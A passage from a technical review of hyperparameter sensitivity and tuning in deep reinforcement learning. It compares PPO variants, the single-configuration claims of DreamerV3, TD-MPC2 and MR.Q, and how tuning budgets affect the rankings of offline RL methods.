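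Another modification applies the symlog function, sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), to the critic's targets, so a target of 1,000 becomes about 6.9. Of the last two, one standardises the observations and the other applies symlog to them.

The grid of 625 settings covered four hyperparameters: the actor's and critic's learning rates (both from 0.00001 to 0.1), the entropy coefficient (how strongly training rewards the policy for staying random, from 0.001 to 10), and λ (how much the algorithm relies on observed rewards instead of the critic's predictions, from 0.1 to 0.9). Each setting ran 200 times on each of five robots in the Brax simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. Testing plain PPO and six variants took about 4.4 million runs (7 × 625 × 5 × 200) of three million steps each.

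### The performance-sensitivity plane

Adkins and colleagues plot each variant as a point, with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and the per-task score on the vertical axis. Plain PPO is the reference point at the centre. The horizontal and vertical lines through it, and a diagonal along which score and sensitivity rise by the same amount, mark out five regions of interest.

Sensitivity is P − F, the per-task score minus the fixed-setting score. Since F = P − sensitivity, every point on the diagonal has the same F as plain PPO. With fixed settings, variants above the diagonal score higher than plain PPO and those below it score lower.

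| Region | Per-task score | Sensitivity | Fixed-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | lower | higher |
| 2 | higher | higher, but by less | higher |
| 3 | lower | lower, and by more | higher |
| 4 | higher | higher, and by more | lower |
| 5 | lower | higher | lower |

Suppose plain PPO had a per-task score of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.20, and so a fixed-setting score of 0.60. A variant with a per-task score of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 0.24 would be in region 2, with a fixed-setting score of 0.64. Another variant with the same per-task score but a sensitivity of 0.32 would be in region 4, with a fixed-setting score of 0.56. Both variants improve on PPO equally when tuned per task, but only the first improves on it with fixed settings.

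No variant landed in region 1. All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both the per-task score and sensitivity. Per-minibatch normalisation fell in region 2. Both kinds of percentile scaling fell in region 4, so they would rank above plain PPO in a paper that tuned per task and below it in a paper that used one setting for all tasks. Symlog on the critic's targets lowered the score and may have raised sensitivity a little. The two treatments of observations made almost no difference to performance. They may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

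These findings run against the common belief that normalisation makes PPO easier to tune, although the best settings on each robot suggest that the belief is partly right. Plain PPO worked best with an entropy coefficient 100 times larger on Walker2d than on Hopper. With percentile scaling, the best coefficients stayed within a factor of ten of each other, as the technique's proponents had promised. But the best learning rate for the actor then differed by a factor of 1,000 between Hopper and Swimmer, compared with ten for plain PPO. The need for tuning seems to have shifted from the entropy coefficient to the actor's learning rate. This evidence is suggestive at most, because several settings can be nearly tied for best.

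The gains also varied by task. At its best settings, per-minibatch normalisation had an average return of 41 on Swimmer, compared with 33 for plain PPO, and 825 on Walker2d, compared with 761. The two were level on Hopper, and plain PPO was slightly ahead on Ant.

Adkins and colleagues contrast their symlog result with earlier work, which tuned none of its variants and found symlog one of the most useful additions to PPO on games without reward clipping (limiting the size of rewards). The tasks may explain the disagreement, because the rewards of five similar robots may not differ enough in size for symlog to help.

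### How many hyperparameters need tuning?

Two methods can have the same sensitivity even if one has a single hyperparameter that needs a new value on each task and the other has a dozen that interact. Adkins and colleagues therefore also measure effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

The calculation starts from the best fixed setting. For every subset of the hyperparameters, it tunes that subset for each task and keeps the rest at their fixed values. Four hyperparameters have 16 subsets, and the existing grid of results covers them all, so no new training is needed. In an invented example, a method scores 0.60 with the fixed setting and 0.80 with everything tuned. The target is 95% of the tuned score, or 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If tuning the best single hyperparameter gives 0.68 and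 tuning the best pair gives 0.77, the effective dimensionality is two, the smallest number of tuned hyperparameters that reaches the target.

For some of the PPO variants, the score levelled off after three hyperparameters were tuned. For others, it rose almost in a straight line up to the fourth, which suggests that all four mattered. Percentile scaling needed more tuned hyperparameters than plain PPO to reach 95% of its peak score, and which of the two scored higher depended on how many the user tuned. When only a few were tuned, percentile scaling did better with a floor than without one.

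The most useful hyperparameters to tune also differed between variants of PPO. For plain PPO, the best single hyperparameter was λ, and the best three were λ, the entropy coefficient and the critic's learning rate. For both kinds of percentile scaling, the best single hyperparameter was the critic's learning rate, and the entropy coefficient was no longer among the best three. With symlog targets, the best single hyperparameter was the actor's learning rate, but the best pair was λ and the entropy coefficient. A user who tunes one hyperparameter at a time, starting with the most important, would miss that pair.

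Omi and colleagues measured how strongly each hyperparameter's value correlates with the score on each task in offline learning. In continuous control, different hyperparameters mattered on different datasets, and the three most strongly correlated accounted for 54% to 78% of the total association. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest correlation for every algorithm. A strong influence doesn't necessarily mean a hyperparameter needs tuning for each task, since the same learning rate could be best on every game.

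### A 2026 test with SAC and PPO

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) made the most direct later use of the sensitivity measure in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They compared SAC with six variants that train the critic differently, and with PPO as an outside reference. Seven of the 14 tasks have continuous actions and mostly involve Brax robots, and the other seven have discrete actions. For each method and task, they drew about 64 hyperparameter settings from a fixed region and trained each with three or five seeds, about 27,000 runs in all.

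They point out that the original sensitivity measure is an absolute difference, which makes weak methods look less sensitive. If scores are never negative, a method with a per-task score of 0.2 cannot lose more than 0.2. They therefore divide the difference by the per-task score. On the continuous tasks, this relative sensitivity was 0.175 for SAC and 0.379 for PPO, so with one fixed setting SAC kept about 83% of its per-task score and PPO about 62%.

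The best variant, which trains the critic on stretches of stored experience instead of single steps, had a relative sensitivity of 0.138 and a clearly higher per-task score than SAC, at roughly the same absolute sensitivity. So a change to an algorithm can raise the tuned score without a matching rise in sensitivity, which none of the advantage normalisations did for PPO. The improvement appeared only on the continuous tasks, and no variant improved on SAC on the discrete ones. Replacing the critic's usual output with an advantage, which Kleuker and colleagues had hoped would make SAC more robust, did not help on either group of tasks.

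Kleuker and colleagues also measured transfer. For each task, they took the setting with the best average on all the other tasks and recorded its score on the one left out. This is the relevant score for someone facing a new task without a tuning budget. It can never beat the fixed-setting score computed from the same results. The transferred setting does at least as well as the best fixed setting on the other tasks and no better on average across all tasks, so it can do no better on the task left out. The best variant kept about 75% of the score it reached with per-task tuning, while PPO lost more than half.

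PPO's results are less certain because Kleuker and colleagues centred the search region on a setting tuned for SAC, and they warn that moving the region can change how the methods rank. The per-task scores also come from the same few runs used to select the settings, so selection bias probably inflates both the scores and the sensitivities somewhat. Still, PPO's heavy dependence on per-task tuning fits what Adkins and colleagues found with far more runs.

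Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied DQN-family agents and proposed a score for how consistently a hyperparameter choice holds up when the training regime changes. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites their work, along with both 2024 studies of sensitivity, to argue that researchers should stop reporting aggregate results because the ranking of agents varies so much between tasks. Patterson and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a small experiment can reliably estimate only averages over tasks. Their own DeepQ result still shows why papers should report per-task scores alongside the average.

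### What the measured sensitivity depends on

To see how much their results depended on the choice of tasks, Adkins and colleagues repeated their analysis five times, leaving out a different robot each time. The points moved, but most variants stayed in the same region relative to plain PPO. They also tried using the return at the end of training instead of the average over training. This was noisier because training can collapse late in a run, and they found it hard to tell where the variants stood.

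The choice of grid also affects measured sensitivity. Adding poor settings doesn't change which ones are best, but it shifts the percentiles used for rescaling. Adding useful ones can raise the per-task score, the fixed-setting score or both, so sensitivity may go up or down. The grid for PPO was wide and coarse, with learning rates a factor of ten apart. Only one of its five λ values was above 0.7, whereas Kleuker and colleagues sampled the corresponding parameter between 0.85 and 0.99 for some of their variants. A finer grid in that range could have changed the PPO results.

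Adkins and colleagues also dropped any setting on which a variant's training diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the other settings, they averaged the runs that did not diverge. A setting that diverges in 5% of runs is therefore scored only on the other 95%, which favors settings near the edge of stability.

Easy tasks can hide a method's sensitivity to its hyperparameters, as the earlier example with three added tasks showed. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained agents in one physics simulator, tested them in another and estimated how much each hyperparameter contributed to the results. HalfCheetah was the most sensitive to the settings, while InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task, stayed stable over most of the ranges. A suite with many tasks like InvertedPendulum will make nearly any method look insensitive,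 and Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could add easy tasks deliberately to get this effect.

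## What does a claim of "a single set of hyperparameters" cover?

PPO loses a large part of its score when it uses the same hyperparameters on every task. Some newer methods are meant to avoid that loss. Their developers run one hyperparameter setting on a hundred or more tasks and report that it performs about as well as methods tuned for each suite. The average score from these runs is a fixed-setting score, F. How well it supports the developers' claim depends on what they left off their list of hyperparameters, how they set up the baselines, and which tasks they looked at while choosing the setting.

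The broadest claim is for DreamerV3. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that it outperformed specialised methods on over 150 tasks from eight domains with a single configuration. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) makes a similar claim for 104 tasks with continuous actions from four suites. Fujimoto and colleagues made one in January 2025 for MR.Q on 118 tasks: five from Gym MuJoCo, 57 Atari games, and 28 Control Suite tasks, each counted twice, once with numerical observations and once with images.

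### How each method tries to avoid tuning

Like the PPO modifications in the previous section, all three methods rescale quantities inside the algorithm before applying the hyperparameters to them. In Atari, a human scores about 12 points at Boxing and 42,000 at Seaquest, so without rescaling, an exploration bonus that is sensible in one game may be overwhelming or negligible in the other.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and trains its actor and critic on short imagined sequences. It passes numerical observations through the symlog function from the previous section. To predict rewards and returns, it outputs probabilities over a row of fixed values, called bins, whose spacing grows exponentially. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bins. Suppose two neighbouring bins lie at 1.72 and 6.39 and the true return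 is 4. The training target is then 0.51 on the lower bin and 0.49 on the upper one, because 0.51 × 1.72 + 0.49 × 6.39 is about 4. The training error depends only on these probabilities, so a task with returns in the thousands does not cause larger weight updates than a task with returns near one.

Dreamer encourages exploration with an entropy bonus, whose coefficient is 0.0003 on every task. To make that value work across tasks, it normalises returns using the percentile scaling described earlier, with the floor at 1. Returns spread over 5,000 points shrink to a spread of 1, while returns spread over 0.2 stay as they are. In a task with rare rewards, such a small spread may be mostly noise, and enlarging it would outweigh the bonus.

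Another device applies to the world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the Nature paper, that earlier world models needed a different weight on one training term depending on image complexity. Dreamer fixes that weight at 0.1 and switches the term off whenever it is already small. When the team removed the devices one at a time on 14 tasks, they found that each helped on average but was critical on only some of the tasks. Adkins and colleagues found that neither return scaling nor symlog targets raised PPO's fixed-setting score, so the benefit may depend on the rest of Dreamer or on a wider range of tasks.

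TD-MPC2 also predicts the consequences of actions. At each step it draws 512 candidate action sequences, each three steps long, and scores them by their predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of later rewards. It then refines the candidates over several rounds. Like Dreamer, it predicts rewards and values as probabilities over bins on a logarithmic scale. TD-MPC2 adds SimNorm, which splits the 512 numbers that describe the current situation into 64 groups of eight and converts each group into positive numbers that sum to 1. This keeps the description from growing without limit. Its predecessor, TD-MPC, had no such limit, and its training diverged even on the walker's "stand" and "walk" tasks.

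Hansen and colleagues found that a carefully tuned schedule of random noise on the actions worked about as well as an entropy bonus. They chose the bonus because it is easier to use with the same hyperparameters on every task.

MR.Q's encoder turns each observation and action into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The rest of the algorithm uses only these embeddings, so it works the same way for a game screen as for a robot's joint angles. The encoder learns by predicting the next embedding, the reward, and whether the episode ends. MR.Q does not plan or simulate future sequences. It also divides the critic's targets by the average absolute reward in its stored experience, which should keep the training error at a similar size across suites.

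### What still varied between suites

| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 12 million weights on the control suites, 200 million elsewhere | 5 million | same, apart from the encoder |
| Replay ratio | 32 to 1,024 | fixed | fixed |
| Discount factor | 0.997 | 0.95 or 0.99, by a rule | 0.99 |
| Action repeat | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 4 |

The replay ratio is the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new step it collects. Action repeat is the number of simulator steps for which the agent repeats each action.

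DreamerV3's replay ratio, the number of stored steps it trains on per action, is 32 on the full Atari benchmark and 1,024 on BSuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks. Each weight update uses 1,024 stored steps and each Atari action lasts four frames, so the agent makes one update every 128 frames on Atari. On BSuite it makes one update per action, which is 128 times as many per environment step. Hafner and colleagues chose the ratio to fit each benchmark's step budget. They used the small network on the control suites because it did as well there as the large one and ran faster.

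In tests on two tasks, performance rose steadily with both network size and replay ratio, so a user can increase both as far as the hardware allows, without the kind of search a learning rate needs. But the scores then depend on the amount of computation used, which ranged from 0.1 GPU-days on Atari 100k to 16.1 on ProcGen, a suite of games with randomised levels.

TD-MPC2's discount factor follows a formula. If an episode has T decisions, then

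γ = (T/5 − 1) / (T/5), kept between 0.95 and 0.995.

On the Control Suite, T is 500, which gives a γ of 0.99. The other three suites, Meta-World and ManiSkill2 (robots handling objects) and MyoSuite (a simulated human hand with its muscles), have a T of 100 and a γ of 0.95. A reward 50 decisions away keeps 61% of its weight under the first value and 8% under the second, so the agent plans for a much longer future on the Control Suite, even though the setting is called "single". Similar rules set the number of steps before training starts and the number of planning rounds, which rises from six to eight when an action has 20 or more components. This increase applies to the Control Suite's Dog and Humanoid, for which TD-MPC needed hand-tuned planning rounds.

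With such rules, TD-MPC2 would probably still count as "complete" in Jordan and colleagues' sense. But the rule for γ does not settle the value when episodes vary in length. Hansen and colleagues then suggest an average length, "a qualified guess", or 0.99, so the user has to choose again.

MR.Q's listed hyperparameters are the same on every benchmark, but its input processing varies. Fujimoto and colleagues follow each suite's conventions: small greyscale images on Atari, colour images for the visual Control Suite tasks, and no preprocessing on Gym. Papers rarely count such conventions as hyperparameters, but they change the effect of the ones that papers do count. For example, MR.Q applies its discount of 0.99 once per decision. On Gym, a reward 100 simulator steps away is 100 decisions away and keeps 37% of its weight. On Atari, each action lasts four frames, so a reward 100 frames away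 is only 25 decisions away and keeps 78%.

### Which side the baselines favour

For most suites, Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with the published scores of the best existing methods, many of which other groups had designed and tuned for that suite. This favours the baselines, because the earlier calculation showed that tuning only one side can inflate that side's lead, and here Dreamer was the untuned side. On DMLab, a suite of 3D mazes and similar tasks, the baselines also had ten times as much experience, one billion steps against Dreamer's 100 million, and Dreamer still scored higher. Using published scores also creates other mismatches. Papers on Atari 100k have used several versions of the environment, and the team set aside the method with the best score there, EfficientZero, partly because it resets levels early.

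The PPO comparison differs because Hafner and colleagues ran PPO themselves, with one setting for all domains. They started from published recommendations, tuned the batch size, learning rate and entropy bonus, used Dreamer's discount factor, and checked that the result matched a highly tuned PPO on ProcGen. Both methods had a fixed setting, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Any remaining imbalance probably favours Dreamer, since its developers had refined it over three generations and spent much less effort on PPO. Dreamer's large lead is also over a PPO that was not tuned per task, and Kleuker and colleagues' results suggest that such tuning would have recovered a good part of the performance PPO lost by using one setting.

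Hansen and colleagues gave SAC and TD-MPC task-specific hyperparameters on the Control Suite and Meta-World, where earlier work had published them. That favours these baselines. DreamerV3 got the values its developers recommend for the Control Suite on all 104 tasks, including the object-handling tasks, where its developers had not tested it. It often failed to converge on Meta-World. Using the same values throughout favours TD-MPC2, but it is also a legitimate test of the claim that DreamerV3 works without adjustment.

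Hansen and colleagues also report an update-to-data ratio of 512 for DreamerV3 and 1 for TD-MPC2. The 512 appears to be Dreamer's replay ratio, which counts stored time steps rather than updates. Each update uses 1,024 time steps, so a ratio of 512 would mean half an update per decision.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran every baseline at its default settings, which for most baselines came from a single suite. TD7, an earlier method by Fujimoto and others, kept its Gym values on the Control Suite, and DreamerV3 kept its Control Suite values on Gym. The team chose MR.Q's values with all the suites in view, so the comparison favours MR.Q wherever a baseline runs on a suite other than the one its defaults came from. PPO ran at the defaults of a popular software library, and the team did not look for a good compromise setting as Hafner's team had. "PPO with fixed hyperparameters" is therefore a weaker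 baseline in the MR.Q paper than in the Dreamer paper.

### Fixed settings away from home

Even so, the MR.Q experiments are useful because they test several general-purpose methods on suites that the methods' developers had not used. The table gives mean scores from 10 runs per task. Gym scores are scaled so that TD3 scores 1, and the Control Suite columns give raw returns.

| Method | Gym | Control Suite, numerical | Control Suite, images |
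|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 602 |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 566 | not run |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 492 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 530 | 463 |
| PPO | 0.45 | 254 | 110 |

The order was different on Atari, where DreamerV3 led with a network about 40 times the size of MR.Q's, and MR.Q beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow. The comparison stops at 10 million frames, and Dreamer's developers never chose a replay ratio for that budget. The Dreamer scores presumably come from partway through its 200-million-frame runs, which had few updates per frame, so the comparison may understate its lead.

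DreamerV3 beat TD3 on Walker2d but scored lower on the other four Gym tasks. On the Control Suite with numerical observations, its average return was at most 22 out of 1,000 on each of the seven Dog and Humanoid tasks, while MR.Q scored between 200 and 967. Dreamer's own evaluation covered 20 Control Suite tasks, but no Dog, Humanoid or Gym tasks. Hansen and colleagues had already seen numerical instability in both DreamerV3 and SAC on the Dog tasks.

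The single configuration did well on a very wide range of domains but failed on new tasks from a suite it supposedly covered. A larger network might have helped, as it did in Dreamer's own tests, but a user following the published recommendations would not have used one. With image observations, no method in the table did well on the Dog and Humanoid tasks. MR.Q's best return on any of them was 216.

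The same happened with TD-MPC2, to a lesser degree. On Gym it scored about the same as TD3 overall, but much higher on HalfCheetah and lower on Hopper and Walker2d. It also needed code changes to handle Gym episodes, which can end early, unlike the episodes it was built for.

Fujimoto and colleagues also changed parts of MR.Q one at a time and measured the effect on each suite over five runs per task:

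| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control Suite, numerical | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error for rewards | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Predict one step ahead instead of five | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| No reward scaling | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| No prediction-based training of the encoder | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |

In the first row, an ordinary squared error replaces the bins. The gain on Gym could be noise, since its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.19, but the loss on Atari is clear, with an interval from −0.86 to −0.73. A team that developed its method on Gym alone would have had a slight reason to drop the bins. If it had dropped them, it would have published a method that seems to need no per-task tuning but does badly on Atari.

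Fujimoto and colleagues credit reward scaling with making one hyperparameter setting robust across suites, but removing the scaling made no clear difference on any suite, since all four intervals include zero. The bins may already provide most of that robustness. Training the encoder to predict what happens next mattered on every suite, so the evidence is much better for the shared embedding than for the scaling.

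### Claims from 2026

Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, claim a single set of hyperparameters for ULD. Its design is very close to MR.Q's, with a shared embedding, bins for rewards, and critic targets divided by the average absolute reward. The baselines again run at their authors' defaults. The results are hard to use as evidence. The paper gives a total of 80 environments, but the suites it lists add up to 94. In the text, ULD beats DreamerV3 on Atari, but in the summary table DreamerV3 leads by 1.00 to 0.94. The same table includes an Atari score for TD-MPC2, which as published handles only continuous actions.

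*R2-Dreamer* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and mainly changes the loss used to train the world model's internal representation. It keeps DreamerV3's other hyperparameter values and applies one configuration to 20 Control Suite tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. Reusing these values requires little new tuning, but they were chosen for a slightly different algorithm.

Other groups sometimes change DreamerV3's configuration when they use it as a baseline. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowered the image resolution, restricted the available actions, raised the replay ratio and cut the discount factor to match the Atari conventions of its new method. The first two changes make the task the same for both methods, but the discount factor is one of Dreamer's own hyperparameters. Cutting it from 0.997 to 0.99 shortens the period over which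 future rewards count from roughly 333 steps to 100, which may have hurt Dreamer. The extra updates from the higher replay ratio should have helped it.

*ForagerSim* (2026), a benchmark for navigation in large changing worlds, includes a DreamerV3 baseline that uses the 12-million-weight network instead of the default 200-million-weight one and replays stored experience differently. Its PPO baseline uses the library defaults. Two tables that both list "DreamerV3" may therefore report results from different settings, even though the method is promoted as using a single set of hyperparameters.

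### The search behind the single setting

A single set of hyperparameters can itself be the result of a search across tasks. Hafner and colleagues list their final values without describing a search, but their explanations of the design show that they did one. They tried other ways of normalising returns and advantages and found no hyperparameters that were stable across domains. They also rejected an alternative to symlog because it did less well on average across domains. The first two generations of Dreamer had already been tested on the Control Suite and Atari. Fujimoto and colleagues write that they drew on earlier work to find "a set of design choices that performs well across benchmarks", and they report results on those same benchmarks.

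Developing a method this way amounts to choosing the setting with the best average over the suite, except that the candidates include whole designs as well as learning rates. Papers do not report how many candidates were tried, so readers cannot compare the tuning budget with that of the baselines.

Suppose a team tries K designs that are equally good on average over all tasks of interest, but each suits some tasks better than others, with a standard deviation of τ across tasks. If the team keeps the design with the best average over M tasks, the selection-bias formula roughly estimates that this average will overstate the design's score on new tasks by about e(K) × τ/√M. With ten designs and 118 unrelated tasks, the overstatement is only 0.14τ. Tasks within a suite are related, though, as the reward-loss experiment suggests. If each of MR.Q's four benchmarks counts as a single independent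 task, the overstatement is 0.77τ. Extra seeds cannot reduce it, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

The remedy is to test on tasks that played no part in development, and two of the three teams did some of this. Hansen and colleagues ran no TD-MPC2 experiments on MyoSuite before the ones they report. TD-MPC2 matched or beat the other methods on nine of the ten tasks, and on the tenth its predecessor learned sooner. The test is small, with three runs per task, but it is clean, because the team had not tried its rules for discount and planning rounds on this body before.

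Hafner and colleagues' nearest equivalent is collecting diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps with few rewards. Training took nearly nine days per agent, too long for extensive tuning, so they used the default hyperparameters. All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. None of the PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA agents did, although the team had tuned learning rates and entropy bonuses for Rainbow and IMPALA. Dreamer's average return at the end was 9.1, against 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of the others. This is strong evidence, but from only one task, and diamonds were still found in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training.

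DreamerV3 did less well when other teams ran it on Gym, Dog and Humanoid. The MR.Q paper reports no held-out suite, so its results on 118 tasks show that one setting can work across four familiar benchmarks, but not how it would do on a fifth. *Building2Building* (2026) repeats a warning from 2021 that repeated evaluation on the same benchmarks may lead researchers to overfit to them, and notes that most existing suites are video games or robots. New suites can expose this problem, but each one is an unseen test only once for a given team. For example, MyoSuite will not be an unseen test for the next version of TD-MPC2, because the team has already seen the current version's scores on it.

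## Does the amount of tuning decide which method wins?

Researchers have to search for hyperparameters whether they use one setting for all tasks or a new one for each, and the amount of searching differs greatly between papers. A poorly tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is. A long search on a few random seeds can also distort results, because it can find a setting that works on those seeds but fails on others. The largest study of poorly tuned baselines comes from offline reinforcement learning.

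### Ten offline methods, 200 settings each

For JumpStart, Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies, at a cost of nearly a million GPU-hours. They compared ten methods that learn from fixed datasets:

- BCQ, CQL (conservative Q-learning), IQL and ReBRAC learn to predict future reward.
- Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the data, and a variant called BCP copies only the better-scoring episodes.
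- Decision Transformer (DT) treats an episode as a sequence to continue, given a return to aim for.
- ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy come from robotics and predict several actions at a time.

Half of the 114 datasets come from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks such as simulated robots, robot hands and mazes. Only BCQ, CQL, DT and the two cloning methods ran on Atari. For nearly every pair of method and dataset, the team tried 200 hyperparameter settings with one training run each, but for VQ-BeT they tried only about 155 per dataset. They chose settings by random search and by a search that favours regions where earlier trials did well. Each run's score is the final policy's average return over 100 episodes, rescaled so that 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

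A search can also be too narrow, and the best settings then cluster near the edges of the allowed ranges. Omi and colleagues checked for this and found that the top 10% of settings were near an edge about as often as the rest.

The study in which IQL overtook BCQ compared the models tuned in this search with the original authors' code and settings, run with three seeds per dataset. The tuned models scored substantially higher. Part of the gap may come from the move to Minari, since the original authors chose their settings for the older D4RL data. But many papers also run their baselines on new tasks with published settings.

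Tuning did not help every method. The original CQL code with published settings did about as well as the tuned version, and CQL still came last in continuous control. Behaviour cloning's reputation improved the most. It often ranked near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but after tuning it ranked in the middle in continuous control. On Atari, BCP came first and plain behaviour cloning second.

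### Good scores come before a stable ranking

Few groups can run 200 trials for every baseline, so Omi and colleagues used their full search to simulate smaller ones. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of methods that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in different orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives τ = (44 − 1) / 45, or about 0.96, and a complete reversal gives −1. In continuous control, τ against the 200-trial ranking was still rising after the scores had levelled off. Once all the methods are near their best, a small late gain by one of them can change the order.

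On Atari, by contrast, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise, but they warn that continuous-control rankings remain sensitive to further tuning.

An earlier study of published results, *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021), had already found that the best method depends on the budget, meaning the number of trained policies a user can test. It calculates the expected return of the best policy among B policies picked at random from a search. Suppose a search produced three policies with returns of 10, 20 and 60. Testing one gives an expected return of 30. Testing two gives a best return of 20 for one of the three possible pairs and 60 for the other two, an average of 46.7. Testing all three gives 60. The calculation needs no new training,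 only the scores of every setting in the search.

They applied it to data another group had released for the Hopper robot. The last column shows what would normally appear in a results table.

| Method | Settings tried | Test 1 | Test 3 | Test 8 | Test 15 | Test all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 |
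| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | – | 2,062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | – | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | – | 1,795 |

Behaviour cloning is best when up to four policies can be tested, and CQL is best beyond that. CRR beats BREMEN when only a few policies can be tested, but BREMEN is better from eight policies on.

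The table also shows how unequal tuning inflates a lead. CQL's final score is 325 points higher than PLAS's, but CQL had 30 settings and PLAS had 15. With 15 policies each, CQL leads by 96 points, so about 70% of the reported lead comes from its extra 15 settings.

The best method doesn't always depend on the tuning budget. In the online experiments of Kleuker and colleagues, the SAC variant that trains its critic on stretches of stored experience led on the continuous tasks at every random-search budget. Readers can be more confident in such a lead than in one measured only after the longest search.

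### Tuning an offline method by testing it online

Offline learning adds a further difficulty, because choosing among trained policies by their real returns means running them in the environment. JumpStart's 200 trials of 100 episodes each add up to 20,000 test episodes for each method on each dataset. That is easy in a simulator, but people usually turn to offline learning because trying out policies is expensive or dangerous, so they could not run such a search.

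Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that many offline papers do this kind of online tuning without reporting how much. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter. By this definition, a paper that gives a different range for each task proposes a different method for each task.

Their protocol counts test episodes instead of policies. For each method, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the method's range. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and tests them one episode at a time. The user chooses the next policy with an upper confidence bound rule, which favours policies that have done well so far and those tested only a few times. After each episode, the score is the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

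Jackson and colleagues tested ten existing methods this way on nine D4RL datasets, and none did consistently well. ReBRAC was best at one or more tuning budgets on five datasets, and IQL on four. Three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth on any dataset outside robot locomotion. Their developers had evaluated them only on locomotion tasks.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average return but an occasional very good episode, better than any from the steadier policies. Jackson and colleagues call these policies distractors. A user who has tried two policies once each has probably not seen such an episode, but one who has tried all eight is more likely to have seen one and to prefer the wrong policy because of it. This selection bias comes from judging policies on single episodes,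 and it shrinks as the user tests each policy repeatedly.

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the protocol to a new method on one ant-maze dataset. The method's expected success rate is 65% after one test, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200, while the best baseline reached 53% with per-task tuning. Reporting only the 84% would hide that the method leads by 12 points before any search and that the rest of its 31-point lead comes from tuning. But the 60 settings in the grid are ones the method's developers thought worth trying, so even one test is a draw from a range they had already narrowed using their knowledge of the method.

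### Differences between settings and differences between seeds

With a budget of 50 runs, a researcher can try 50 hyperparameter settings once each or ten settings five times each. Omi and colleagues compared how much scores vary across settings with how much they vary across seeds. For each pair of method and dataset, they took a setting at the 95th percentile and trained it with five seeds. Scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 pairs, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings. If a researcher has tried only a few settings for a baseline, running more seeds gives a more precise score for a setting that may be bad.

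Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much across settings as across seeds. Each setting ran only once, so its score depends partly on its seed. Much of the difference between good settings may therefore be noise, and picking the best of 200 would favor settings that had lucky seeds.

To avoid that, Omi and colleagues score a method on each dataset by averaging its top 25% of settings. This average is still somewhat optimistic. If all 200 settings were equally good and their scores had normal noise with standard deviation σ, the best one would overstate the truth by about 2.7σ and the top-quarter average by about 1.3σ. In practice many settings in the top quarter are a little worse than the best, which lowers the average. The IQM and optimality gap were nearly identical to those from the five-seed runs, and the continuous-control rankings agreed with τ = 0.94 by IQM (roughly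 one swapped pair out of 45) and τ = 0.83 by optimality gap (roughly four).

### Defaults borrowed from other tasks

Many papers leave their baselines at a library's default settings. Omi and colleagues measured what this costs, and whether better defaults exist. They built a new default for each method in four steps:

1. On each of the other tasks, keep the top 10% of settings. With 200 trials, that is 20 settings per task.
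2. Pool them across all those tasks.
3. For each numerical hyperparameter, take the median of the pooled values. If the search sampled the hyperparameter on a logarithmic scale, take the median on that scale.
4. For each choice between categories, take the most common one.

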